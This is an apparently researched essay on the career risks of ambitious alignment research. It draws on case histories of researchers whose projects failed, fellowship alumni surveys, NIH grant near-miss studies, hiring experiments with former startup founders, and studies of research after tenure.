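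Hao and colleagues count a paper as "using AI" if it applies AI methods to a scientific problem, and they trained a language model to identify such papers from their titles and abstracts. The most common methods include neural networks for analysing images and principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique. Musser mistakenly describes the study as flagging papers that AI had wholly or partly written. A biologist who wrote every word herself but used a neural network to sort pictures of cells would count as an AI user, while a geologist who had a chatbot draft a paper about fieldwork would not, unless the title or abstract showed some use of AI methods in the research.

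The threefold gap also has more to do with who uses AI than with what AI does for them. Hao and colleagues class scientists by whether they have published a paper that uses AI, so people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. The study's supplement has a fairer comparison, between scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers and others who had done about equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers, which is a useful advantage but far smaller than threefold. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

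The study covers six natural sciences and deliberately excludes computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment. Papers published since 2023 show similar patterns, but that period is too short to follow researchers' careers. So the study can't show how much today's AI systems raise a researcher's publication count.

Its results on subject matter may be more relevant to long-shot research. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers and clustered in areas with plenty of data. A researcher trying to define what a goal is has no dataset to feed to a neural network. If AI of this kind speeds up publication mainly where data are plentiful, it widens the gap in publication counts between incremental and foundational researchers, even if neither group's ability changes.

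Newer AI systems can help with theory as well. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, suggests that AI methods for generating mathematics and making it checkable by computer may have begun a significant period in the field's history. According to The Next Web, it warns that people may come to choose research questions because they suit automation rather than because experts think them important. It also asks mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use, take personal responsibility for the correctness of their results, and not name AI systems as authors.

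An employer who sees a new theorem on a CV can no longer assume that the first author had the main idea, because it may have come from an AI model. A statement disclosing AI use may help, but only if the employer opens the paper. A theorem that took someone two years of thought adds no more to a publication count than one that a model proved over a weekend.

Counts could lose their meaning as a result. Amato and colleagues already blame counting in part for a rise in incremental papers, dishonest reviewing rings and submissions written largely by AI. They warn that a person can build an impressive-looking record from dubious items. If nearly anyone can finish a safe project, finishing one proves little. In the invented hiring example from the previous section, a finished safe project raises an employer's confidence that a candidate is strong from 50% to 64%. Suppose AI cut the failure rate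 on safe projects to 2% for strong candidates and 10% for weak ones. A finished safe project would then raise that confidence only to 52%, and candidates with a failed long shot would be at less of a disadvantage against those who had finished a safe project.

Employers may instead keep counting papers and expect more of them. If the typical applicant goes from four papers to eight, a candidate with two falls from half the usual number to a quarter. This can happen even if nobody believes the extra papers mean anything, because a selector with 2,000 applications still has to discard most of them quickly, and a minimum number of papers is easy to apply and defend.

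Publication counts will probably come to matter less in final hiring decisions, where employers can set work tests, read a paper properly or call a referee. They may come to matter more in the first cut, at least where employers haven't replaced them with a test. Alignment employers who already rely on tests and personal knowledge would then be affected least, and university departments with hundreds of applicants would be affected most.

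A researcher who finishes a failed three-year long-shot project at the end of 2026 would be at a disadvantage if selectors first screen candidates by publication count. Their last papers date from 2023 or earlier, when each one probably took more work than a similar paper does now, but a selector who only counts papers will treat them as equal to a rival's papers from this autumn.

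## What has happened to researchers whose ambitious projects failed?

A few alignment researchers have written publicly about projects that they or their employers gave up on. Some soon found other work in the field, and others ran out of money and left.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and started in 2016 as a research student, running experiments on what happens when people interrupt an AI system as it learns. He then supported himself with part-time work while writing software that he hoped would persuade alignment organisations to hire him, but none did. Between January 2019 and January 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month.

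In that time Möhn built a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to copies of themselves. He also drew up 23 possible research projects and ran experiments for one of them, about mistakes by the person who oversees an AI system's training. By his own account, the results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him. Two funds then rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, accepted him and picked his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while he took part. He decided to go back to software.

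Möhn gives many reasons for the failure, including too little mathematics, too much dawdling, and living too far from other researchers to build relationships with them. Two weeks after publishing the post, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had been to chase results and jobs before learning the basics of machine learning. Nine months later he wrote that starting with projects may have been fine, but that he should have kept to one area. Outsiders should be careful about drawing lessons from his case, since he changed his own mind about it this much.

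He didn't leave the field completely. From October 2020 he coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp. His profile on LessWrong, the forum where he first published the post, now points to projects "we're sponsoring" at the organisation Ashgro, so he seems to have found a supporting role.

Möhn might have had just as much trouble with a less ambitious project. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a similar ending for a software developer who did no long-shot research. The developer, who had a first-class philosophy degree, took a master's in Canada to move into AI policy, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, as well as posts elsewhere, and didn't get a single interview.

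### Leaving a theoretical programme

Thomas Kwa's year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for theoretical work, was much closer to a pure long shot. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he says he joined in September 2022 and was "betting on a long tail outcome" from a collaboration between two colleagues. His team first tried to characterise the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment fails to keep up. They then looked for basic insights into how an idealised goal-directed mind would think. Most of the time, they examined a problem for a few days to a few months, found that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and dropped it.

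Around March 2023 Kwa realised the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on, and he went part-time. He left in September, "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team had produced. The team's confidentiality rules discouraged members from sharing ideas, so outsiders had even less work to judge.

Kwa says he learned to think more concretely about cognition and gained a much better view of the alignment problem, but he feels the team learned very little from the directions it abandoned. So a failed long shot may teach a researcher less than they hoped. Benson-Tilsen recommends finding the fundamental reason an approach can't work. Noticing that a problem is intractable is easier and probably teaches less. Kwa concludes that people need far more research experience before they have a hope of succeeding at such work.

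He next looked for projects with better feedback, especially in interpretability and in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He wanted collaborators who had either a relevant doctorate or two papers at leading machine learning conferences. In 2025 he was first author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He doesn't seem to have lost much more than the year to the failed project, perhaps because he cut back on it after six months and then moved to work whose results others could easily judge.

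Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* he writes that he had spent about six months on a research agenda called Conditioning Predictive Models and expected to publish it soon, but that he might end up working on something completely different, as he had the last time he wrote up a big agenda. Dropping that earlier agenda didn't stop Anthropic from hiring him, and by 2024 he had his own team there. He had written up his agendas for others to read, which Kwa's team mostly hadn't done with its ideas.

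In mid-2024 MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the kind of mathematical theory of agents described in the first section. MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that this work would produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after a little over a month without a job. Discussions about the closure, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year, and he hadn't yet secured any funding. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary.

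Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same research, and he did. His main question is when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. By September 2026 he had a job pursuing it at Resolution, an organisation that focuses on automating alignment research. Jeremy Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski and three others will continue MIRI's line of research there. Gillen had been on Kwa's team. After their disappointing project, Kwa moved to work that is easier to measure, while Gillen stayed with theory, although he thinks it is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon.

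Demski lost his job when his employer stopped believing in his research, and another employer took up the work about two years later. Nobody had shown that the research was wrong when he lost the first job, or that it was right when he got the second. A researcher on a long shot can therefore suffer the career consequences of failure long before anyone knows whether the idea has failed.

Demski and Hubinger were already well known in the field when they needed work, while Möhn says he lacked relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. This fits what employers told MATS Research about relying on personal knowledge. But Möhn also had less training and lived across the Pacific from most alignment organisations, so his case doesn't show how much of the difference was due to reputation.

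### The people who don't write posts

Public accounts of failed projects come from people who were willing to describe a disappointment and expected someone to read about it. Someone who takes a banking job after two bad years and stops visiting the forums leaves no such account. Nobody has tracked everyone who began an ambitious alignment project in a given year to find out where they ended up.

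The closest evidence comes from training programmes, which know who attended. In 2024 the MATS fellowship surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Only 46% of the alumni answered the survey, which implies a total of about 157. Around 56 respondents said they were still doing alignment work. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the true share still in alignment would be 36%, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people who have left have less reason to fill in a form about their progress in alignment.

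A few respondents were leaving alignment research or had already partly left. One was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and wrote, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Neither would be likely to write a public post about their experience.

Later figures look better but have similar problems. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, and MATS advises treating its results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Christopher Clay avoided this problem in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by examining 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80% of alumni seemed to still be working in AI safety. He calls that figure directional, since he produced it quickly with AI tools and his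 own judgement of what counts as safety work. His sample also leaves out fellows who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those who stayed in the field may have been moving from one short post to the next.

Outcomes are very different for people at an earlier stage. AI Safety Camp, which Möhn couldn't afford to attend, commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This figure and the one for MATS mostly reflect who gets into each programme. The camp lasts a few weeks and is meant for people new to the subject, while MATS chooses its fellows from a large pool of applicants.

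Like the MATS figure in the first section, none of these separates long shots from safer projects. The 80% figure means that most people who get through a selective programme stay in the field for at least a while, which is encouraging, but the rate could be that high even if most of those who attempted long shots had left.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

Biomedical science has much better records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications for its main research grant, the R01, and mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists whose applications between 1990 and 2005 scored just either side of the cut-off. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The 561 narrow winners received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years,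 and the 623 near misses got nothing from that application. The two groups started with similar publications, citations and institutions, so later differences are probably due to the funding decision.

A year later, the share of scientists still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow winners. Wang and colleagues used the cut-off to estimate the causal effect, and found that a near miss added 12.6% to the chance of leaving permanently within ten years. The near misses had all trained for years and come close to winning a major grant. Winning a first grant did not guarantee a second. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 scientists who won their first grant of this kind from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% of them had failed to win another.

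The near misses who stayed published about as many papers per person as the narrow winners, although they had received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. A similar gap remained in the next five years.

Selection can't account for the whole gap between the near misses and the winners. If rejection drives out weaker scientists, those who remain will look better even if they learned nothing from it. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners from the comparison until the same share remained in both groups. They removed the winners with the most papers and the fewest highly cited ones, which made the remaining winners look as good as possible, and the near misses still came out ahead. Changes of topic, institution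 or collaborators didn't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the near misses may have worked harder or become more determined, but they couldn't observe effort or determination.

This doesn't mean that rejection benefits scientists as a group. Suppose, using invented retention figures, that 69 of every 100 narrow winners and 57 of every 100 near misses stay, and that each person who stays publishes ten papers. At the rates above, both groups produce about 92 highly cited papers, but twelve more people among the near misses have lost their research careers. The near misses would produce more highly cited papers than the narrow winners if more people stayed in both groups, and fewer if fewer people stayed.

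An alignment researcher whose three-year project has failed is in a worse position than the near-miss scientists in the study, who were turned down before doing the work and still had the record that had almost won them a grant. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses. The exit rate seems more likely to carry over than the better performance of those who stayed, since many alignment researchers live on one grant at a time and would have less to keep them going after a rejection. The better performance may depend on having a good record and a nearly successful proposal to build on.

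Katalin Karikó is probably the most famous scientist to have stayed after a setback. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her after she had spent years failing to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. She stayed on at the lower rank, and ten years later she and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the molecule's building blocks could stop it from provoking inflammation. Companies relied on that discovery for COVID-19 vaccines, and the pair won a Nobel Prize in 2023. People tell Karikó's story because her research succeeded, and they are unlikely to write about a biochemist who lost a post in the same year over an idea that turned out to be wrong. Her case shows that a demotion can be a mistake, but it can't be used to estimate how often persistence succeeds.

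### The cost of changing subject

Many researchers who give up on an agenda will need a new topic, and switching has a downside too. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how far researchers move from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents. For papers, it compares the journals a new paper cites with those the same researcher cited before. The more the journals differ, the larger the pivot.

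The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty and found it almost everywhere in science. It held even for COVID-19 research in 2020, when results were in high demand. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, papers on the disease had more impact than average, but their impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

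Moving far from earlier work may not fully explain the pivot penalty. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), raises other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thinks the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more.

The study's comparison of large pivots with small ones is also less relevant to someone leaving a failed agenda, because many of the small pivots continue research that was going well. A theorist who has concluded that an approach can't work doesn't have that option. Changing fields may reduce the impact of their next paper, but they may not produce one at all if they stay, so the penalty is a better guide to how far they should move than to whether they should move. Kwa left agent theory for neighbouring parts of alignment,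 where he could still use what he knew about the problem. A theorist who went into biosecurity would probably be moving much further by this measure.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people with short track records escape most of the penalty, even though they have less expertise and reputation to leave behind. It reports that applicants to doctoral programmes from another discipline already do worse in admissions, although few of them have had time to build a reputation anywhere. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

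The same study has suggestive evidence that the penalty in admissions shrank by about three quarters when one of an applicant's referees had published in the discipline the applicant wanted to enter. Alignment hiring differs from doctoral admissions, but a trusted referee seems to matter in both. A theorist who wants to move into interpretability could start a small joint project with someone in that area while still working on the long shot. If the theory fails, the collaborator would already know the theorist's work well enough to recommend them.

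## What do the job searches of former startup founders show?

Nobody seems to have measured how employers respond to researchers whose long shots failed, but economists and management scholars have studied a similar group, startup founders. Founders also spend years on a project that will probably fail, and many then apply for ordinary jobs with an unusual CV. Some raise venture capital, which is money from investors who back many young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. More than 75% of venture-backed companies ultimately fail, according to *Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2023).

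Founders are also easier to study than alignment researchers. An experimenter can invent applicants who differ only in whether they once started a company, apply for real jobs in their names, and count the callbacks (positive replies from employers).

### Fictitious applicants for software jobs

Botelho and Chang (2023), in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, sent 2,400 such applications from early-career applicants for entry-level software engineering jobs in six US metropolitan areas. Each application described one of three people, chosen at random. *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth?*, from Smith School of Business, describes two of them as technical co-founders, one whose startup had failed and one whose startup had succeeded, and the third as an employee of a tech startup. All three had similar skills. Because the third had also worked at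 a startup, the comparison shows how employers respond to founders in particular, and not just to people from small companies.

The work was tedious. Chang told Moser in *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award* that she applied for jobs eight to ten hours a day for a month and a half, while Botelho checked 36 email accounts every day for replies.

Former founders received 43% fewer callbacks than the employees did. Successful founders did worst, with 33% fewer callbacks than failed founders. The estimates in Botelho and Chang's appendix imply roughly these callback rates:

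| Applicant | All firms | Firms more than ten years old | Firms ten years old or younger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup employee | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Founder of a failed startup | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Founder of a successful startup | 11% | 7% | 16% |

A failed founder would have to send about three applications to get as many callbacks as an employee would get from two. This is a real disadvantage, but a determined applicant could overcome it.

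Botelho and Chang conclude that employers worried mostly about fit and commitment, meaning whether a former founder would settle into the organisation and stay. The low rate for successful founders supports this, because employers who mainly doubted founders' ability should have preferred the ones whose companies succeeded. Success raised an employer's opinion of a candidate in the invented hiring example, but here it hurt the candidate's chances. Someone who has already built a successful company presumably looks more likely to leave and build another.

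Employers may still have doubted failed founders' ability. For example, the callback rates would match the table if worries about fit lowered a failed founder's rate by five percentage points and doubts about ability lowered it by another three, while worries about fit lowered a successful founder's rate by thirteen. Recruiters may also have wondered why a successful founder wanted an entry-level job. The experiment does show that, for these jobs, something about successful founders put employers off more than failure did.

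Proof of three years' hard work won't reassure a recruiter who expects a former founder to quit within a year. This difficulty differs from the hidden-action problem, in which employers can't see how hard someone worked.

Botelho and Chang attribute the overall result to older firms, which a summary of their article describes as more bureaucratic. This makes sense if the main worry is fit, since a newcomer has more to fit into at a firm with settled routines. But most of the difference between older and younger firms concerns successful founders. At older firms, failed founders were nine points behind employees, and at younger firms they were six points behind. That three-point difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so a failed founder can't count on doing much better at younger firms.

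### What worries recruiters

Other experiments have found similar penalties, and some asked evaluators for their reasons. In *A Founding Penalty*, Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022) also sent made-up résumés to employers. Having founded a company reduced the chance of an interview for men but not for women. In an accompanying survey experiment, participants recommended men for an interview less strongly if they had been founders, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. They expected former founders to be less committed and to fit in less well, but had fewer of these doubts about women.

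In an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, Kacperczyk and Younkin offer the possible explanation that employers often don't see women as typical founders, so they don't assume that a woman who started a company has a founder's unwanted traits. They also say that employers thought former founders were less competent. The published abstract mentions only fit and commitment, but the earlier wording is another reason not to rule out that employers also doubted founders' ability.

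Botelho and Chang also varied their applicants' gender and found no difference. Recruiters they interviewed afterwards said that technology companies were especially keen to interview women, which may have hidden a difference that would appear elsewhere. Women may also be at a disadvantage later in the hiring process. In *Moving Forward or Falling Back*, Botelho, Fehder and Miric (2023) used LinkedIn data on the jobs former founders got, and found that men were up to 23% more likely than similar women to return at a higher level than they had held before founding. Women did better than men at firms with more women, but worse at firms with fewer. These results are too varied to predict confidently how gender affects job searches after a failed alignment project.

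At Rutgers University, Feng and three colleagues gave 219 people with corporate recruiting experience a job description and three résumés each. The candidates had nearly identical qualifications, but some had owned a business. According to Rutgers' *Study Reveals Hiring Bias Against Former Business Owners* (2024), participants were less likely to recommend the former owners, and the result was similar before and after the pandemic. The announcement calls the difference statistically significant but doesn't give its size. Danni Wang, one of the researchers, says some recruiters see a founder's habit of making decisions alone and taking risks as a red flag.

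In *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?*, Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023) asked 275 people with recruiting experience to pick the best of four candidates, two of whom had last worked as founders and two as executives. Founders were 23% to 29% less likely to be the top choice. Among recruiters with no wish to start a company, the odds of preferring a founder were about 60% lower. The gap was narrower among recruiters who had considered starting one, especially in small firms. Rutgers likewise reports that recruiters who had run businesses were more open to former owners, as were female recruiters and recruiters new to their company.

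Ding and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of judging a founder more than Botelho and Chang do. A recruiter may never have heard of the startup, and its history may be too short to show whether the founder did good work. In a second experiment, with 325 business students, opinions of founders' ability varied with the evaluator. Students who hoped to start a business rated founders more highly on competence, leadership and impact, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society.

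Recruiters surveyed for *Entrepreneurs not wanted* (Waddingham and Zachary, 2023) had both kinds of worry. One said that former business owners "are used to being the one who makes all the decisions". Others feared that founders would leave to start another company, that their skills wouldn't transfer, or that people who had worked alone might not work well with others. The more than 700 hiring professionals studied were less likely to interview former owners, whether they had sold their businesses or closed them. Former owners' chances fell the longer they had been away from ordinary employment. The bias was weaker for jobs with a lot of autonomy, such as developing new lines of business, than for jobs with many rules, such as legal compliance.

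Recruiters who doubt former founders' commitment may be partly right. Fortune (2024) reports that former entrepreneurs leave jobs at a higher rate than other employees. This doesn't show whether a particular applicant will leave, but it suggests that a founder can't dispel the doubt just by calling it a stereotype.

### Founders who moved up

*Failing Just Fine* seems to show the opposite. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues matched founders of venture-backed companies to a database of more than 130 million online CVs. They measured a job's seniority by the median number of years after graduation at which people first held that title. In the largest IT firms, for example, "software engineer" has a seniority of 5 and "lead software engineer" has a seniority of 12.

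They then compared 12,043 founders who had listed jobs both before and after their startups with similar peers. Each founder's peers had graduated from a similar college within two years of the founder, and their first recorded jobs had the same seniority as the founder's. They were also working in the same industry, at the same level, when the founder held their last job before the startup. In their next job after the startup, founders were 2.7 to 4.2 years more senior than these peers and had estimated wages 14% to 24% higher.

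Founders whose companies failed also got more senior jobs than their peers, though these jobs were 1.4 to 1.7 years less senior than those of successful founders. These founders had spent an average of 4.6 years on their startups, longer than many alignment researchers spend on one long shot. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues conclude that founders with venture backing don't seem to risk their future earnings.

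However, Amornsiripanitch and colleagues define failure broadly. In the 2022 version of their paper, a startup counts as failed if it went out of business, sold for less than investors had put in, or was still private and had raised no money for three years. Many of the founders of these startups must have had a working product and a team that could vouch for them.

The wage and seniority measures are also imperfect. CVs don't list salaries, so wages are estimated from typical pay for an occupation. The most common titles after a startup include chief executive, director and mentor. The seniority scores account for company size, but a former founder who becomes a part-time adviser may still appear to have been promoted.

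### Why the results differ

Both sets of results could be right, because they describe people at very different career stages. The applicants in Botelho and Chang's experiment had started companies instead of taking ordinary first jobs. The average founder in the CV study had reached a seniority of nearly 15 before starting a company, while the average career in the data levels off at about 12. An established manager who spends four years on a failed startup still has their earlier experience to show employers, whereas the startup may be most of a recent graduate's CV.

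The studies also measure different outcomes. A callback is only the first step towards a job, so a founder could receive fewer callbacks than a colleague and still end up with a better job. Many experienced people find jobs without sending applications to strangers, and a founder might hear about a post from an investor, a customer or a former colleague. Botelho told Moser that a chief executive who met the same applicants might like their experience, even though recruiters didn't, and he advises former founders to use their networks.

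Data on the jobs people got can miss those who never found one. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, since Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found a later job for almost 90% of the matched founders whose companies had failed, been sold or gone public. But people who did badly may be less likely to keep an online CV in the first place.

Selection is a more serious concern. Botelho and Chang assigned founding experience at random, so their founders and employees were equally able on average. Investors, however, try to fund exceptional people. Even before starting their companies, the founders in the CV study had reached jobs 2.0 to 2.9 years more senior than people with similar education and first jobs. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues address much of this by comparing founders with peers who had reached the same level just before the startup. But two people with the same title can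 have very different prospects, and the one who persuades investors to put in millions might have advanced faster even without the startup. For this reason, the paper describes its results as suggestive correlations.

If the gain is real, it could come from what founders learn, from the people they meet, or from employers who treat an investor's money as a sign of quality. In the last case, a well-known investor's backing would help a failed founder get hired regardless of what the founder had learned.

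Studies of earnings support the idea that former founders' prospects depend on what kind of founder they were. Ding and colleagues' review finds that most studies show lower pay soon after people return to employment, but the long-term evidence is mixed. In one American study, former entrepreneurs earned at least as much as people who had never been entrepreneurs, while in Belgium they earned about 27% less five years after returning. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people who left successful firms earned more when they returned to employment, but those who left poorly performing firms did not. They also cite research in which entrepreneurs who incorporated a business or employed other people later earned more, but self-employed people did not.

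### How well the comparison fits alignment

Botelho and Chang's experiment applies most directly to alignment researchers who give up on the field and look for ordinary software jobs, as Möhn decided to do. They would apply to the same sort of employer as the fictitious founders did, with an equally unusual work history. If their last job was "independent AI safety researcher", a recruiter might well wonder whether they could take instructions and whether they would leave as soon as someone funded their research again.

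The size of the penalty is much less certain. It could be larger for a theorist, who may have written almost no code for three years, than for a technical co-founder, who has at least spent the time building software. But the theorist hasn't shown any wish to start a rival company, which might reduce the penalty. Employers also badly wanted software engineers when Botelho and Chang ran their experiment, and they may be pickier when they have more applicants.

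A founder who applies for a software job is switching to a different kind of work, but a researcher who has lived on a small grant to work on alignment obviously cares about the subject. An alignment employer may instead doubt the researcher's commitment to the employer's projects. A new hire who still believes in their old theory might spend half the week on it, or leave when a grant comes through. Anthropic's London advert states a preference for collaborative work, which suggests that at least one employer thinks about this.

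Failure might then mildly reassure an employer, because a candidate who can explain exactly why their idea can't work is unlikely to go back to it. A candidate whose idea still looks promising has more reason to leave, as a successful founder does. But the penalty for success probably doesn't fully carry over to alignment research. Selling a company is weak evidence of how well someone will maintain a bank's software, while a major result in alignment is direct evidence that a person can do what an alignment employer needs.

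Alignment employers may also mind independence less than ordinary software firms do. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed evidently want people who can work on their own. Researchers often take part in hiring, and those who have tried a long shot themselves may judge a failed one more kindly, as recruiters with business experience do with founders. Many of the field's organisations are also young, although Anthropic, founded in 2021, has grown quickly. Ding and colleagues found that like-minded recruiters were less sympathetic to founders in larger firms.

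The kind of job probably matters as well. If Waddingham and Zachary's result about autonomy holds in alignment, three years of solitary work should count against someone less when they apply to lead a new research direction than when they apply to join a large engineering team. However, jobs leading new research usually require a stronger record.

The favorable findings for venture-backed founders are the least likely to apply to researchers on long shots. An investor's decision to back a founder is an endorsement that is public, easy to understand and expensive enough to be credible. Someone who has lived on savings while working alone on a definition of goals has no such endorsement, and often no product, staff or customers either. A place on a highly selective fellowship, or a grant from a respected funder, could partly substitute for an investor's endorsement if the employer knows how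 hard it was to get. Without one, an independent researcher looks more like the self-employed people in the earnings studies, who gained nothing when they returned to a job.

A researcher who attempts a long shot inside a known organisation is somewhere in between. Although the project produced little, Kwa could say that MIRI had chosen him and that he had worked with a team there. An employer who had never heard of the project could still ask his colleagues about him.

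Weak evidence suggests that failed founders do better in places where people are used to startup failure. In the 2022 version of *Failing Just Fine*, the seniority gap between failed and successful founders was roughly 60% smaller in California. California's startups may differ in other ways, and Amornsiripanitch and colleagues call the finding only suggestive. But it fits the earlier argument that employers judge an unexplained failure less harshly when many good people have failed. If that argument is right, alignment researchers who fail at long shots would make it easier for later researchers who fail to get hired, provided that employers know what they attempted.

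Ding and colleagues' method would test this better than sending fictitious applications to alignment employers, who would ask people they trust about the candidate and discover that nobody had met them. An experimenter could show hiring managers four similar CVs, vary whether the candidate spent the last three years on a failed theory or on incremental papers, and ask whom they would interview. The main obstacle is finding enough participants, because Ding and colleagues used 275 recruiters and alignment may not have that many people who make hiring decisions.

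## Should tenured and senior researchers carry the riskiest bets?

The simplest reason to want established researchers to take on alignment's riskiest projects is that a tenured professor earns the same salary whether a five-year project works or fails. A newcomer whose project fails may run out of money and leave, and the field then loses whatever they learned.

Established researchers also have a good track record, so an unexplained failure does them less damage, as in the hiring example. But the hidden-action problem remains. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep write in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* that "trying to do something innovative and failing looks a lot like shirking." They draw on work by the economist Gustavo Manso, which suggests that universities may have to guarantee people's jobs if they want innovation.

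Experience should improve the research as well. A long shot can fail because its central idea was wrong, or because of a bug, a badly designed experiment or a collaborator who never delivered. Suppose the idea has a 10% chance of being right and the project also needs four ordinary steps to go well. If a newcomer gets each step right 80% of the time and an experienced researcher 95% of the time, the newcomer succeeds about 4% of the time and the experienced researcher about 8%.

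The experienced researcher's failures are more informative too. With these invented numbers, the idea still has a 6% chance of being right if the newcomer fails, so someone else may want to try it again, but only a 2% chance if the experienced researcher fails. The example assumes both start with equally good ideas, though an experienced researcher would presumably choose a better one.

Failures by respected people may also lead employers to judge other failed long shots less harshly.

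### What alignment researchers say about experience

Alignment researchers who stress experience tend to talk about skill more than careers. In his 2023 advice to newcomers, Richard Ngo wrote that many junior researchers want to do "conceptual research". He tells them to assume that such work is useless until somebody turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. He says senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work may eventually be able to step back and think mainly about high-level solutions, but juniors can't plan on this because doing so will predictably steer them away from useful work.

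A newcomer could follow this advice and still take a long shot, because proving theorems about agents meets Ngo's standard even if the larger theory is never completed. But Ngo thinks success in alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions, which is a lot to ask of someone just starting out. He wasn't optimistic about any of the theoretical directions he listed, though he thought even partial successes could be a big deal.

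Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote on LessWrong that he wished the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and he thanked people whose ambitious projects hadn't worked out. One commenter replied that the median researcher is probably new to AI safety, and maybe to research, and so shouldn't be much more ambitious. The commenter would have agreed if Braun had given more weight to experienced people. Braun answered that his remark about the median was "very much a finger to the wind" and that he encourages narrow projects, especially for new researchers, but he still wants people to notice when they are doing narrow work and to know why.

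Another commenter wrote that people with ambitious research programmes tend to have less experience, and called this too bad because experience is extremely important and hard to value. Someone else wrote that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting directions they don't yet know how to scale up.

These are impressions, and nobody in the exchange had counted anything. If experienced researchers really are less ambitious, whether to push them into long shots depends on why. They may have a team and a reputation they don't want to risk, in which case more security or encouragement could change their minds. Or they may have learned that most ambitious ideas can't work. Pushing them would then be a mistake, because their reluctance would be part of the good judgement that makes them attractive candidates.

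### What professors do after tenure

Tenure can be used to test whether job security makes researchers bolder, because professors receive it on a known date. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members in 15 disciplines who got tenure at American universities between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

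The average professor's publication rate rose until the year before tenure, then stayed close to that peak. Output stayed high in fields that mostly work through laboratories or large teams, including computer science, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few professors in any field stopped publishing altogether. Professors' publication rates were most alike in the year before tenure and then spread out again, as one would expect if the tenure decision had been pushing everyone towards the same target.

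The change in output follows tenure more closely than age. It appeared at the same point relative to tenure whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate. Tripodi and colleagues found no comparable break in the publication rates of similar graduates who had moved to Europe or joined government laboratories.

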